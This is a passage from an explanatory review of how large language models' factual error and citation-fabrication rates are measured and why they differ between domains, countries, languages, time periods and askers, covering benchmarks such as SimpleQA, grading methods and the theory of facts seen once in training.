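Their human checks support the warning. Two people with a degree in the field judged whether the evidence supported each claim in a sample. Abu Ahmad and colleagues measured how far the pairs agreed using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.57 in life sciences but only 0.06 in arts and humanities. The raw agreement rates are closer, at 85% and 73%, because kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when most claims get the same verdict. Even so, a score for the humanities means little if two educated people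 agree on the right answers barely more often than chance.

The evidence was also worse in the humanities, where VeriScore drew on Facebook more often than on any other website. VeriScore's formula also lowers the score of any paragraph with fewer than about 19 claims. The models' paragraphs contained 22 claims on average in engineering but only 17 in arts and humanities. A paragraph with 17 claims would score about 94% even if all of them were supported. SciFactCheck is therefore useful for comparing models within a field, which is what Abu Ahmad and colleagues built it for, but it doesn't measure how much more often models are wrong about philosophy than about biology.

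### Recent measurements in law and medicine

Law has the longest record of published error rates. The best-known figures come from Dahl and colleagues, who in 2024 tested models on questions about US federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports the error rates they found as 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2. Both models are now several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from these figures.

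Later measurements are mostly lower, but they haven't fallen steadily. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports an experiment in which successive OpenAI models wrote legal documents. GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its case citations, while the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o invented 1.23%. The rate rose again in more recent models, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 still did worse than the best of those GPT-4o versions. The same paper cites an evaluation of commercial legal research tools, which look up documents before they answer. These tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although some vendors had marketed them as free of hallucinations.

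*Commit or Abstain?* also mentions a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts show that the problem is growing in the courts, but they don't give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. The increase could come entirely from wider use.

In the most recent results, *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and checked whether the sections they cited exist. When answering from memory, the best models almost never invented a citation. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of its citations, and a version of it with extra legal training invented 11.1%. Of the 19,815 invented citations across all models, 16,209 named a law that isn't in the statute book, and most of those came from two models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. An error rate for law calculated from all 33 models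 would therefore mainly reflect the weak ones.

Medical researchers have also concentrated on references. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* covers neurocritical care, the treatment of patients with life-threatening brain injuries and illnesses. Of GPT's references, 27% were to publications that don't exist, including clinical trials and guideline updates, compared with 50% of Grok's. These fabrications made up 39% of GPT's faulty references and 68% of Grok's, so about 69% of all GPT's references and 74% of Grok's contained an error. Grok's error rate is almost twice GPT's if only fabrications count, but about the same if a wrong author or page number counts as well. The fabrication rate matters more to a doctor, because a reference with a misspelled author still leads to real evidence.

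### Differences inside a domain

Error rates can differ as much between topics in one domain as they do between domains. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders and searched for every reference by hand. The model had fabricated 4 of 68 references on major depression (6%), 17 of 60 on binge eating disorder (28%), and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder (29%), a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. The last two disorders are less familiar to the public than depression, and researchers have published less about them.

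The 23-point gap is nearly the same as the one Naser found between AI and structural engineering. An evaluator who tested "mental health" by asking only about depression would get much better results than one who asked about body dysmorphic disorder.

However, Linardon and colleagues had only one model write six reviews, with 176 references in all, and a model that makes an error early in a review may repeat it. The effect of narrowing the subject was also inconsistent. For binge eating disorder, the model fabricated 17% of references in a general review and 46% in one about digital treatments. For body dysmorphic disorder, the rate fell from 32% in the general review to 24% in the narrower one, though with so few references this difference could easily be due to chance.

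In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 subfields of computer science and checked 331,809 of them. Averaged over the models, the share of invalid references ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries. This 51-point gap is more than twice as wide as Naser's, although all 40 subfields belong to one discipline. Part of the reason is that Xu and colleagues compared 40 groups and Naser four, and the highest and lowest rates tend to be further apart when there are more groups. The classification seems sound, since people who checked 400 of the references that the program had marked as invalid confirmed 392.

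Even models with low overall error rates had high rates in some fields. DeepSeek's model had the lowest overall rate, 14%, but its rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a category for miscellaneous computer science. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 22% overall and 97% in digital libraries. The prompt caused at least one extreme result. Every reference that Grok 4 Fast gave for artificial intelligence was invalid, mostly because it had combined parts of the example papers in Xu and colleagues' prompt.

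In law, the type of source can affect error rates as much as the topic does. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) examines the statutes and court precedents that models mentioned in their exam answers. Annotators marked 14.8% of the statute mentions and 66.9% of the precedent mentions as hallucinations. Rates also differed widely between subjects, and criminal procedure had the highest, at 41.4%. An evaluation of Japanese legal knowledge could therefore report an error rate 52 points higher if it tested precedents instead of statutes.

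The mix of topics and types of fact within a domain therefore matters as much as the mix of domains. If a test covers only one or two topics in a domain, those topics may make the domain look better or worse than another.

### Why rates from separate studies cannot be ranked

Published error rates don't reliably rank domains, because they can vary widely within a single domain. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on programming tasks and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages they mentioned didn't exist. Next to the 27% and 50% for references in neurocritical care, programming looks far safer than medicine. But the rates for law alone run from about 1% for invented cases to 88% for Llama 2's answers about federal cases, so an evaluator could rank law above or below either domain by choosing a different study.

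One reason is that researchers count different things as errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* counts only cases that don't exist, so a real but irrelevant case passes. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the source should also have to support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, court and period. The choice of definition can more than double the error rate. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered Fan and colleagues' research questions without web search, the reference itself was faulty for 39% of claims, but the source failed to support the content for 84%.

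Studies also calculate error rates from different totals. In the test of software packages, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages of the five models as a share of packages mentioned (5.0%) and the lowest as a share of responses (2.2%). It refused almost a third of the prompts, and a refusal counts as a response without an invented package.

Finally, separate studies rarely use the same models, which can make comparisons between domains misleading. In Fan and colleagues' results, GPT-5-nano's error rate was 18 points lower in law than in medicine, and the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning was about 40 points lower. But if one team had tested only GPT-5-nano on law and another had tested only GPT-5.2 with reasoning on medicine, they would have reported error rates of 77% and 74%, and a reader would conclude that models are slightly more reliable in medicine.

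## What is missed when the questions are in English and have one checkable answer?

A list of domains specifies the subjects of a test, but it doesn't specify which countries the facts come from, what language the questions are in, how recent the facts are or who is asking. A model's error rate can change with each of these even within the same subject. Evaluators also usually require one short, undisputed answer per question, which excludes some kinds of knowledge from every domain.

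### Place

A model's knowledge of the law is hard to compare between countries because the laws themselves differ. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by asking three models from late 2024 to solve the same 100 practical problems for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The problems came from a Reddit forum for legal advice and covered housing, employment, family, and crime and traffic. The models had to name a law and summarise it, and two lawyers compared each summary with the law's text. The lawyers found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. The rates for major errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%.

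Sydney's disadvantage depended on the topic. For employment problems, where Australia has a national law, the error rate was 41% for Sydney and 43% for Los Angeles. For housing, which state law governs, it was 79% for Sydney and 55% for Los Angeles. The models cited the New South Wales tenancy act 32 times and never summarised it correctly. An evaluator who tested Australian law only on employment would have found no disadvantage.

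References show a similar pattern across more countries. Kim, Kipchumba and Min (2025), in *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication*, asked four small or mid-priced models for journal articles on how people in ten countries look for and use information. Each article had to come with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for a paper. More than 80% of the DOIs didn't work for India and Bangladesh, compared with about 48% for the United Kingdom and 50% for South Korea. (Naser credits this result to Mugaanyi and colleagues, who published a different study of citations.)

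The 80% figure only approximates the rate of invented papers. Some real papers have no DOI, and a model that has to supply one may make it up. Kim and colleagues mention a check of a Kenyan eye-health journal in which 45% of the references had no DOI. But they didn't check whether a working DOI belonged to the paper the model had named, so they missed some fabrications. They also didn't test any country in the World Bank's lowest income group, where the rates could be even higher.

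A newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, still had large gaps. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested it with about 120 English questions on each of Africa's 54 countries. The model answered 40% correctly overall, from 29% for Chad to 58% for Morocco, and did better on comparable questions about the United States and the United Kingdom than on those about any African country. Each country's figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so small differences between countries mean little.

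The kind of fact also mattered. Leading models knew capitals, leaders and landmarks, but almost none of the official statistics on fertility, mortality and the economy. An evaluator who asked only about well-known facts would overestimate how well models know Africa. Some of this weakness applies to numerical facts in general, since in an earlier test of knowledge about US counties, models had 57% accuracy on narrative questions and less than 16% on numerical ones.

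Some comparisons find no disadvantage for poorer or less documented countries. In *Assessing AI-Generated Autism Information for Healthcare Use*, ChatGPT's answers scored 3.97 out of 4 for the United States, 3.94 for England and 3.93 for Türkiye. Scores this close to the maximum may mean the questions were too easy to reveal a gap. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) covers 18 indicators of AI policy in 177 countries. Its analysis needed 15 statistical components to account for 90% of the variation in accuracy, whereas one or two would capture most of it if the main cause were a divide between rich and poor countries. A country's results depended more on which indicators the questions were about. An evaluator therefore has to vary place and type of fact together, since neither alone predicts the error rate well.

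SimpleQA can reveal little about such gaps. According to *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), 362 of its 4,326 questions (8.4%) refer to the Global South, and 128 of those are about Colombia. The other 234, or 5.4% of the test, cover the rest of the Global South.

### Language

Error rates in different languages are comparable only if the questions ask for the same facts. *FactNet* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was wrong on 22%, 36% and 44% of the questions it answered across three tiers of languages. But each tier used a different sample of facts, so the rise could be due to the facts as much as the languages.

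*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 freely downloadable models on the same items in 14 languages. Developers had tuned the models to choose among fixed options and give each a probability. Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English, by 3.5 points on average. Accuracy fell further on knowledge questions, by an average of 13 points in Swahili and 20 in Tamil. The loss also depended on the underlying model. On knowledge questions in Tamil, models built on Qwen3.8 lost 33 points and those built on Gemma 4 lost 13.

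The models' confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy. Du and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each model so that 95% of the answers above it were correct in English. At the same threshold in Tamil, only 90% were correct. If a model abstained below this threshold, the share of its answers that were false would be twice as high in Tamil as in English, and an English test would not reveal the difference.

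An English test translated by a language model would understate how much worse models do in other languages. Du and colleagues compared such translations with human ones for 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the models scored higher on the machine translation in all 23, probably because its wording stays closer to the English original. On a reading test in Tamil, the gap to English was 15 points with the human translation and 6 with the machine translation.

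A wrong answer in Tamil can mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but can't retrieve it in Tamil. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, tried to separate the two. Working with native speakers, they collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from school, university and professional exams, covering 91 languages and 86 countries. They had GPT-5.5 translate each question into English and tested the models on both versions. The table shows accuracy in the original language, then in English. "Local facts" are those that GPT-5.5 judged hard to find outside local-language or specialist sources.

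| Model | Facts that don't depend on place | Well-documented regional facts | Local facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% / 76% | 86% / 82% | 75% / 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% / 76% | 86% / 83% | 73% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% / 76% | 83% / 82% | 67% / 61% |
| Qwen 3-32B | 64% / 72% | 63% / 73% | 43% / 45% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 38% / 54% | 38% / 58% | 30% / 35% |

The two smaller models did better in English, while the three commercial models did better in the original language, especially on local facts. The commercial models also lost one to six points in English on facts that don't depend on place, such as physical laws, so faulty translation probably explains some of their losses. After subtracting those points, all three still scored five or six points higher on local facts in the original language. An English test would therefore underestimate what these models know about local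 matters, and overestimate what the smaller models can tell someone who doesn't ask in English.

Some facts seem to be missing from the models. On 13.6% of the regional questions, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. These questions were concentrated in particular countries, and among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. A question with a wrong answer key would produce the same result, so the true share of missing facts is probably a little lower.

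Other experiments confirm that models often store facts they can't retrieve in the language of the question. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025) took facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages and asked models about them in the other 11. Models struggled even with facts they could recall well in the article's language. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) used the same questions and told models to work out where a fact came from, then reason in a language of their choice. Accuracy rose by 15 points, compared with 6 points when the models reasoned in the language of the question. The models had no search tools, so they must have already stored the facts they recovered.

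Researchers can also control what a model learns in each language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an English model that was trained further on Persian text. When the researchers removed every mention of a fact's subject from the Persian text and made the wrong options hard to rule out, they found very little transfer from English. Transfer between these languages is demanding because they share neither a script nor much vocabulary, but the result shows that it is unsafe to assume a model that answers correctly in English will also do so in Persian.

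### Time

SimpleQA covers only lasting facts from before 2024. Jackson and colleagues preferred up-to-date sources for AA-Omniscience, but fewer than 2% of the first version's questions depended on information that first appeared in 2025, the year the test was released. Scores on both tests therefore mostly reflect older, stable knowledge.

Models seem to do worse on recent publications. All ten models in Naser's study did worse when asked for recent papers than for foundational ones, by 12 to 24 points. In Kim and colleagues' results for high-income and upper-middle-income countries, about 45% to 55% of DOIs were faulty for papers dated from the late 1990s to the 2010s, compared with 65% to 75% for papers dated in the 2020s. But the models supplied these dates, so a tendency to put recent dates on invented papers would produce the same pattern. Naser's comparison is more convincing because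 he chose the period in the prompt.

The effect may be smaller for other kinds of facts. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026), small models hallucinated at an average rate of 79.6% for 2020 and 82.3% for 2022. *NaijaFacts* concludes that the age of its African facts did not make them hard.

None of these studies measures what happens when a fact changes. Tax thresholds, treatment guidelines and the holders of public offices change over time, and a model's training data may contain far more about an old answer than the current one. Evaluators often add a date to such questions so that the answer never expires, for example by asking who was prime minister on 1 March 2024. The question then no longer tests whether the model names the current officeholder when asked without a date. To test that, evaluators have to keep updating the answers, and scores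 from different months will be based on different facts.

### The asker

Most benchmark questions come from people who know what information matters. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks therefore measure how well models serve lawyers. A lawyer who asks a question has already put the facts in order, removed the irrelevant ones and identified the legal issue. People without lawyers often bury important facts in a long story or leave them out, and may describe their problem using popular misconceptions about the law. About three quarters of the 20 million civil cases that US state courts receive each year involve at least one party without a lawyer.

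Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from a law exam benchmark and tested three small OpenAI models on altered versions. They added a typo every two, three or four words, surrounded the question with sentences about beautiful scenery, or scattered such sentences through it. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the three models changed. They call the experiment preliminary, and it only imitates lay users, who rarely make a typo in every second word or describe scenery when asking a legal question. Because they counted only correct answers, we can't tell whether the models gave more wrong answers or failed to answer more often.

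Leaving facts out of a question may do more damage than misspelling words. Lou and Shin cite an experiment in which models given incomplete requests assumed the missing details without saying so 41% of the time. A tenant who doesn't say which country she lives in could get an accurate summary of another country's law.

Even researchers who start from lay people's questions may remove what makes them difficult. Curran and colleagues rewrote the Reddit posts they used as one or two neutral sentences followed by a single question, and removed words that pointed to a particular country. This made the three cities comparable, but the error rates apply to people who can state their problem that clearly. Asking each question in both its original and rewritten forms would show how much the wording matters.

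### What one short answer leaves out

Evaluators have good reasons to require a single short answer. Automatic graders rarely make mistakes on such answers, whereas even experts can disagree about longer ones. The two lawyers in Curran and colleagues' experiment graded the same 201 legal summaries with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, which is respectable but far from full agreement. If two models are a few points apart, disagreements of this size could decide which one ranks higher. Short answers also let an evaluator test dozens of models cheaply and count a wrong answer in law the same way as one in health.

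Requiring one checkable answer excludes even some everyday questions. Wang and colleagues, who built MACE, give the example of asking for a great scientist in 2025, a question for which nobody could list every acceptable answer. On MACE's questions, which do have complete lists, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 48% on questions with one right answer to 62% on those with six. Its confidence, measured by how often repeated answers agreed, fell from 51% to 36%. If someone asks for a headache remedy, a model may alternate between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, both correct. A system that abstains when its answers vary would then withhold correct answers, and a test with one right answer per question can't detect this.

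Contested history is harder to grade, because people disagree about which answers to accept. Romanou and colleagues group disputed events with speed limits, as matters where the accepted answer depends on the country. Evaluators can then grade the questions against a country's exam, but a model earns the point by agreeing with the exam, even if the exam is wrong. If evaluators drop such questions instead, the score can't show whether a model presents one side's account as settled.

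The language of the question can also determine which account a user gets. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (*Where's Waldo?*, 2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language, after changing a fact such as a date or a name in the English article so that the two conflicted. The models' answers mostly followed the article in the language of the question. People asking the same question in Korean and in English could therefore get different answers, and each answer would look correct to an evaluator who checked only the article in the language of the question. The conflicts were artificial and the models were given the articles to read, so the experiment doesn't show how models answer from memory about real historical disputes.

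Other questions have answers that are matters of degree. The risk of taking ibuprofen with blood pressure medicine depends on the drugs, the dose and the patient's kidneys. An evaluator can instead ask which class of drugs ibuprofen belongs to, which is easy to grade but tests different knowledge. Practical know-how, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is deteriorating, is hard to test for a similar reason. *Whose Facts Count?* finds that the SimpleQA questions that demand a single answer from written records are the same ones that leave no room for oral or community knowledge.

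Finally, advice can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose someone tells a model that they have a sudden headache, the worst of their life, and gets this reply: "Most headaches are harmless. Stress is a common cause. Ibuprofen relieves pain. Rest can help." All four statements are true, but this person may have bleeding in the brain and needs emergency care.

### Ways to grade longer answers

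Claim-by-claim grading, the method behind FActScore, works for answers of any length and shows which statements are wrong. It would give the headache reply 100%, because it checks only what the reply says, not what it omits. It also needs a source that covers the topic, and there may be none in English for a local custom in Chad. The method is therefore least reliable for some of the places that short English questions already cover worst.

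A scoring guide written by experts can penalize omissions. For the headache question, a doctor might award five points for telling the person to get emergency care, two for asking about symptoms such as weakness or a stiff neck, and one for explaining the danger. The reply would score zero out of eight under this hypothetical guide. A guide can also separate serious errors from trivial ones. Under the definitions Curran and colleagues gave their annotators, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar overall error rates for Los Angeles (45% and 43%), but Claude's rate of major errors was almost twice as high (25% against 13%).

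Applying such guides takes a lot of expert time. Two lawyers had to look up the law for 900 answers to cover three models and 100 problems, and new models would require the same work. An automatic grader could reduce that work, but experts would first have to check that it applies the guide as they would. Answers also earn points only for what the guide's writers thought of, and another doctor might give the emergency advice all eight points. Because the resulting scores are not error rates, a model that earns 60% of the points in both health and law may be wrong more often in one than in the other. Evaluators should therefore report these scores separately from the results on short questions.

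For contested questions, a scoring guide can include points for describing the main positions and who holds them. An evaluator can also ask the same question in several languages and count how often the accounts conflict, without deciding which is right. This comparison catches the behaviour Ki and colleagues found, but a model that repeats the same one-sided account in every language would pass.

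Know-how is the hardest kind of missed knowledge to test. Experts can grade a model's instructions for ploughing a field or calming a frightened patient, but this tests only the part of the skill that people can put into words. Community knowledge also requires graders from the community. Romanou and colleagues worked with native speakers but collected mainly exam questions, so their test mostly covers local knowledge that someone had already written an exam about.

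## Why do measured error rates differ between domains?

A model may get more questions wrong in one domain because it knows less about that domain, or because the questions there are harder, fewer answers count as correct or the answer key contains more mistakes. For example, when Naser found that models fabricated more references in structural engineering than in AI, the models may have known less of the engineering literature, or the databases used to check the references may have listed less of it. Only the first explanation gives engineers a reason to trust models less.

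### Facts that appear once in training

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. During post-training, developers teach it to answer questions helpfully. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) proves that a base model will make some errors even if everything in its training text is true.

The proof applies to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. Birthdays are the main example, since a person's name doesn't reveal the date. The proof also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, and that people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and co-authors concede that real training text doesn't match users' questions in this way, but they expect the mismatch to cause even more errors.

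Pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities in its training text, so base models tend to be calibrated. In this proof, calibration means that statements to which a model assigns high probability make up about the same share of its output as of its training text. Suppose a model has seen the answers to 80% of the birthday questions people ask. If it is calibrated, it gives birthdays it has seen about 80% of the time. The other 20% of its answers concern people whose birthdays it has never seen, and nearly all of these are wrong because it can't distinguish the true date from the other 364.

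The mathematician Alan Turing found a way to estimate the share of facts that a text leaves out, using the observations that occur exactly once. If many birthdays appear only once in a text, more text of the same kind would probably contain many new ones. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two unknown people once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so the estimate is that 20% of birthday mentions in further text would be new. Dividing by the four people instead of the ten mentions would wrongly give 50%.

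Ten mentions are far too few for the proof, which subtracts three corrections from the seen-once share. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the seen-once share, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a text mentions birthdays 100 million times and s is 20%. The first two corrections come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of the questions wrong. With only a million mentions, the minimum falls to about 8%. For yes-or-no questions, where w is 1, the formula gives no minimum above zero.

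A domain with many facts that appear only once in the training text, such as the decisions of local courts, should therefore have a higher minimum error rate than one whose facts are often repeated, such as national capitals. But this doesn't explain most of the measured differences. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the bound and found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. Many of the comparisons between disciplines count invented references, so the differences they find need another explanation. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one form of the earlier bound guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements it leaves out.

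Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on very simple models, which learn only which word tends to follow which. They controlled the training data, which consisted of facts about films. As the seen-once share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the formula because the models also became less calibrated.

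Miao and Kearns then tried to reduce false statements by deliberately making models overconfident. Late in the training of T5-Small, a small language model, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, and the model made about 40% fewer false statements. Repeating examples late in training had the opposite effect on two GPT-2 models. All three models are tiny by current standards, so the experiments support the general relationship but don't show how large it is in a commercial model.

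### Post-training and abstention

The bound holds only for base models. Kalai and co-authors point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and never be wrong. Post-training can move a model toward this behavior, but most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and co-authors examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions. With a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

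A model that abstains more can have a much lower error rate without knowing more, as the SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini show. Similarly, if a developer trains a model to be more cautious about medicine than about sport, the model may have a lower error rate in medicine even if it knows less about medicine.

### Common and rare facts

Models also make mistakes about facts that appear many times in their training text, and they make more of them on subjects that are written about less. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt to ask 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. They estimated each topic's share of the training text by counting the scholarly works about it. In 37 of the models, scores tended to be higher for topics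 with more works.

Among 16 models that Smith and colleagues analysed in more detail, the number of parameters explained 42% of the variation in scores, and the number of works on the topic explained another 18%. According to their fitted formula, having ten times as many works on a topic raises the score about as much as doubling the model's parameters. Even the largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works.

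Smith and colleagues suggest that models store more facts than they have room to keep apart, so the facts interfere with one another. Repetition makes a fact stand out more, and a larger model has less interference. Their results fit this account but don't prove it, because the researchers couldn't change how often a topic appeared in training.

Topics with more works also have more possible correct answers. A model asked about climate change can choose ten famous papers from over a million, while the rural dropout topic has only 32 works. Smith and colleagues also found that the largest Llama 3.1 model could recall less famous papers than the smallest, a result less open to this objection. Among the references each model recalled correctly, the median paper had 806 citations for the largest model and 2,419 for the smallest.

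A model may have learned a rare fact and still answer a question about it wrongly, as can happen with questions in other languages. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the Wikipedia passages leading up to 2,150 facts. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in this familiar context, and as recalled only if the model could answer all four ordinary questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they didn't reason before answering.

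Calderon and colleagues found that models miss rare facts mainly because they fail to recall facts they have stored. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. It recalled 85% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages, but only 63% from the least viewed. When the model reasoned first, this gap narrowed from about 21 points to 12.5. Evaluators may therefore find a smaller difference between well-known and obscure domains if they allow reasoning. The study used only Wikipedia, which developers probably favour as training text, so models may well have stored a smaller share of the facts in less documented subjects.

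*LMEnt* (2025) counts how often the training text mentions the people, places or things that a fact connects, and concludes that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns or forgets. When a fact first appears in training may also matter. Studies are hard to combine because, as *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, researchers define and measure rarity in incompatible ways. For example, Smith and colleagues counted scholarly works while Calderon and colleagues used page views, and a subject can be common by one measure and rare by the other.

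### Extra training on science

In SciFactCheck, Abu Ahmad and colleagues compared seven models fine-tuned (trained further) on scientific papers with the general models they came from. The science models did worse overall, although more training on a subject should help if models make mistakes because they have seen too little about it. The median score for factual support fell from 0.67 to 0.63 when the evidence was a survey article, and from 0.65 to 0.60 when it came from web searches. Scores for references fell in every pair. For Qwen3-32B, for example, the score fell from 0.37 to 0.23.

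There were exceptions in factual support, such as OpenScholar, a science model that looks up papers, which did slightly better than its general counterpart when the evidence came from web searches. The differences in factual support are also small compared with the weaknesses of the tools that measured them. On a sample of claims, human verdicts agreed with those of the survey-article tool barely more often than chance (kappa 0.05), and only modestly with those of the web-search tool (0.27).

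The fine-tuned models differ in their training texts and methods, so the cause of the decline is unclear. Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the models may have lost some of their earlier knowledge, or learned the assertive style of scientific papers without learning more facts. The science models did use more confident language while assigning lower probabilities to their own words. A developer's claim that a model specializes in a domain is therefore poor evidence that it makes fewer mistakes there.

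### Missing facts and learned errors

A model can also give a wrong answer because it learned a false claim, such as one of TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions. The seen-once bound excludes these errors because it assumes that the training text is true. Frequency makes these errors more likely, not less, because a model learns a myth better the more often people repeat it. This would explain why larger models did worse on TruthfulQA.

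Asking a question several times helps separate learned errors from missing facts. Kalai and co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn. Answers that vary this much suggest that the model never learned the fact or can't recall it. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, it has probably learned an error, unless the reference answer is wrong.

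Two domains with the same error rate may need different remedies. Training a model to abstain when its answers vary could prevent many wrong answers about birthdays, but it would do little about a health myth that the model repeats consistently. Developers have to correct that kind of error directly, and Kalai and co-authors report that post-training does reduce common misconceptions.

### Answer types, reference answers and graders

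Even if a model knew two domains equally well, its measured error rates could differ between them. One reason is that some domains have more questions with numerical answers, which leave more room for near misses. When asked how many UN volunteers served in 2019, a model that replied 8,333 was wrong under SimpleQA's original grading because the reference answer was 8,282. Haas and colleagues introduced a margin of about 1% for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, which made this reply correct. This change would lower the measured error rate more in a domain full of measurements than in one full of names.

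Measured error rates also depend on the form of the question. If a Wikipedia article states that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, an evaluator can ask where Oasis played their first gig or which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the article, and 74% when the question reversed it. With multiple-choice questions, the reversed order was no harder for any of the 13 models. A test that used multiple choice in one domain and open questions in another would mix this effect with any difference in knowledge between the domains.

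Models may also do worse when they have to answer several questions at once. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 small models on groups of five related questions, asked both separately and as one long question. In the long version, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact to 30% for the fifth. Some of this decline could be because easier facts came first, but almost all the models also did worse overall on the long questions than on the separate ones.

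Faulty reference answers may also be more common in domains where facts change or sources disagree. Suppose a model gets 5% of questions wrong in each of two domains, but 2% of the reference answers are faulty in the first and 12% in the second (all invented numbers). If the grader marks every reply to a question with a faulty reference answer as wrong, the measured error rates are about 7% and 16%.

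Grader errors can also shrink a real difference between domains. If a grader gives the wrong verdict on a random 5% of replies, true error rates of 10% and 40% become measured rates of 14% and 41%. That grader error rate is realistic, since Obaid ul Islam and colleagues' grader disagreed with a human on 8% of short answers and 5% of long ones.

Some graders err in only one direction. Smith and colleagues used a program to verify references, and when people checked its work, all 17 disagreements were over real papers that the program couldn't confirm. Naser's audit had the same weakness.

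### Removing the easy questions

Evaluators often use difficulty filtering, which removes questions that models already answer correctly. The developers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of advanced academic knowledge, rejected every question that a leading model could answer at the time, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the test came out in early 2025, but the filter was bound to produce low scores at first. Filtering leaves room for better models to show progress, but it can also hide differences between domains.

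Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 questions in each of two domains. In domain A, 80% of the questions are easy, and in domain B, 20% are. The model answers every easy question correctly and misses half of the hard ones.

| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 800 | 200 |
| Hard questions | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 400 |
| True error rate | 10% | 40% |
| Error rate without the easy questions | 50% | 50% |

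The model is four times as likely to be wrong in domain B, but the filtered test shows no difference. Filtering can also reverse which domain has the higher error rate. If the model missed 60% of the hard questions in domain A, its true error rate there would be 12%, far below domain B's 40%, but the filtered test would show 60% for domain A and 50% for domain B.

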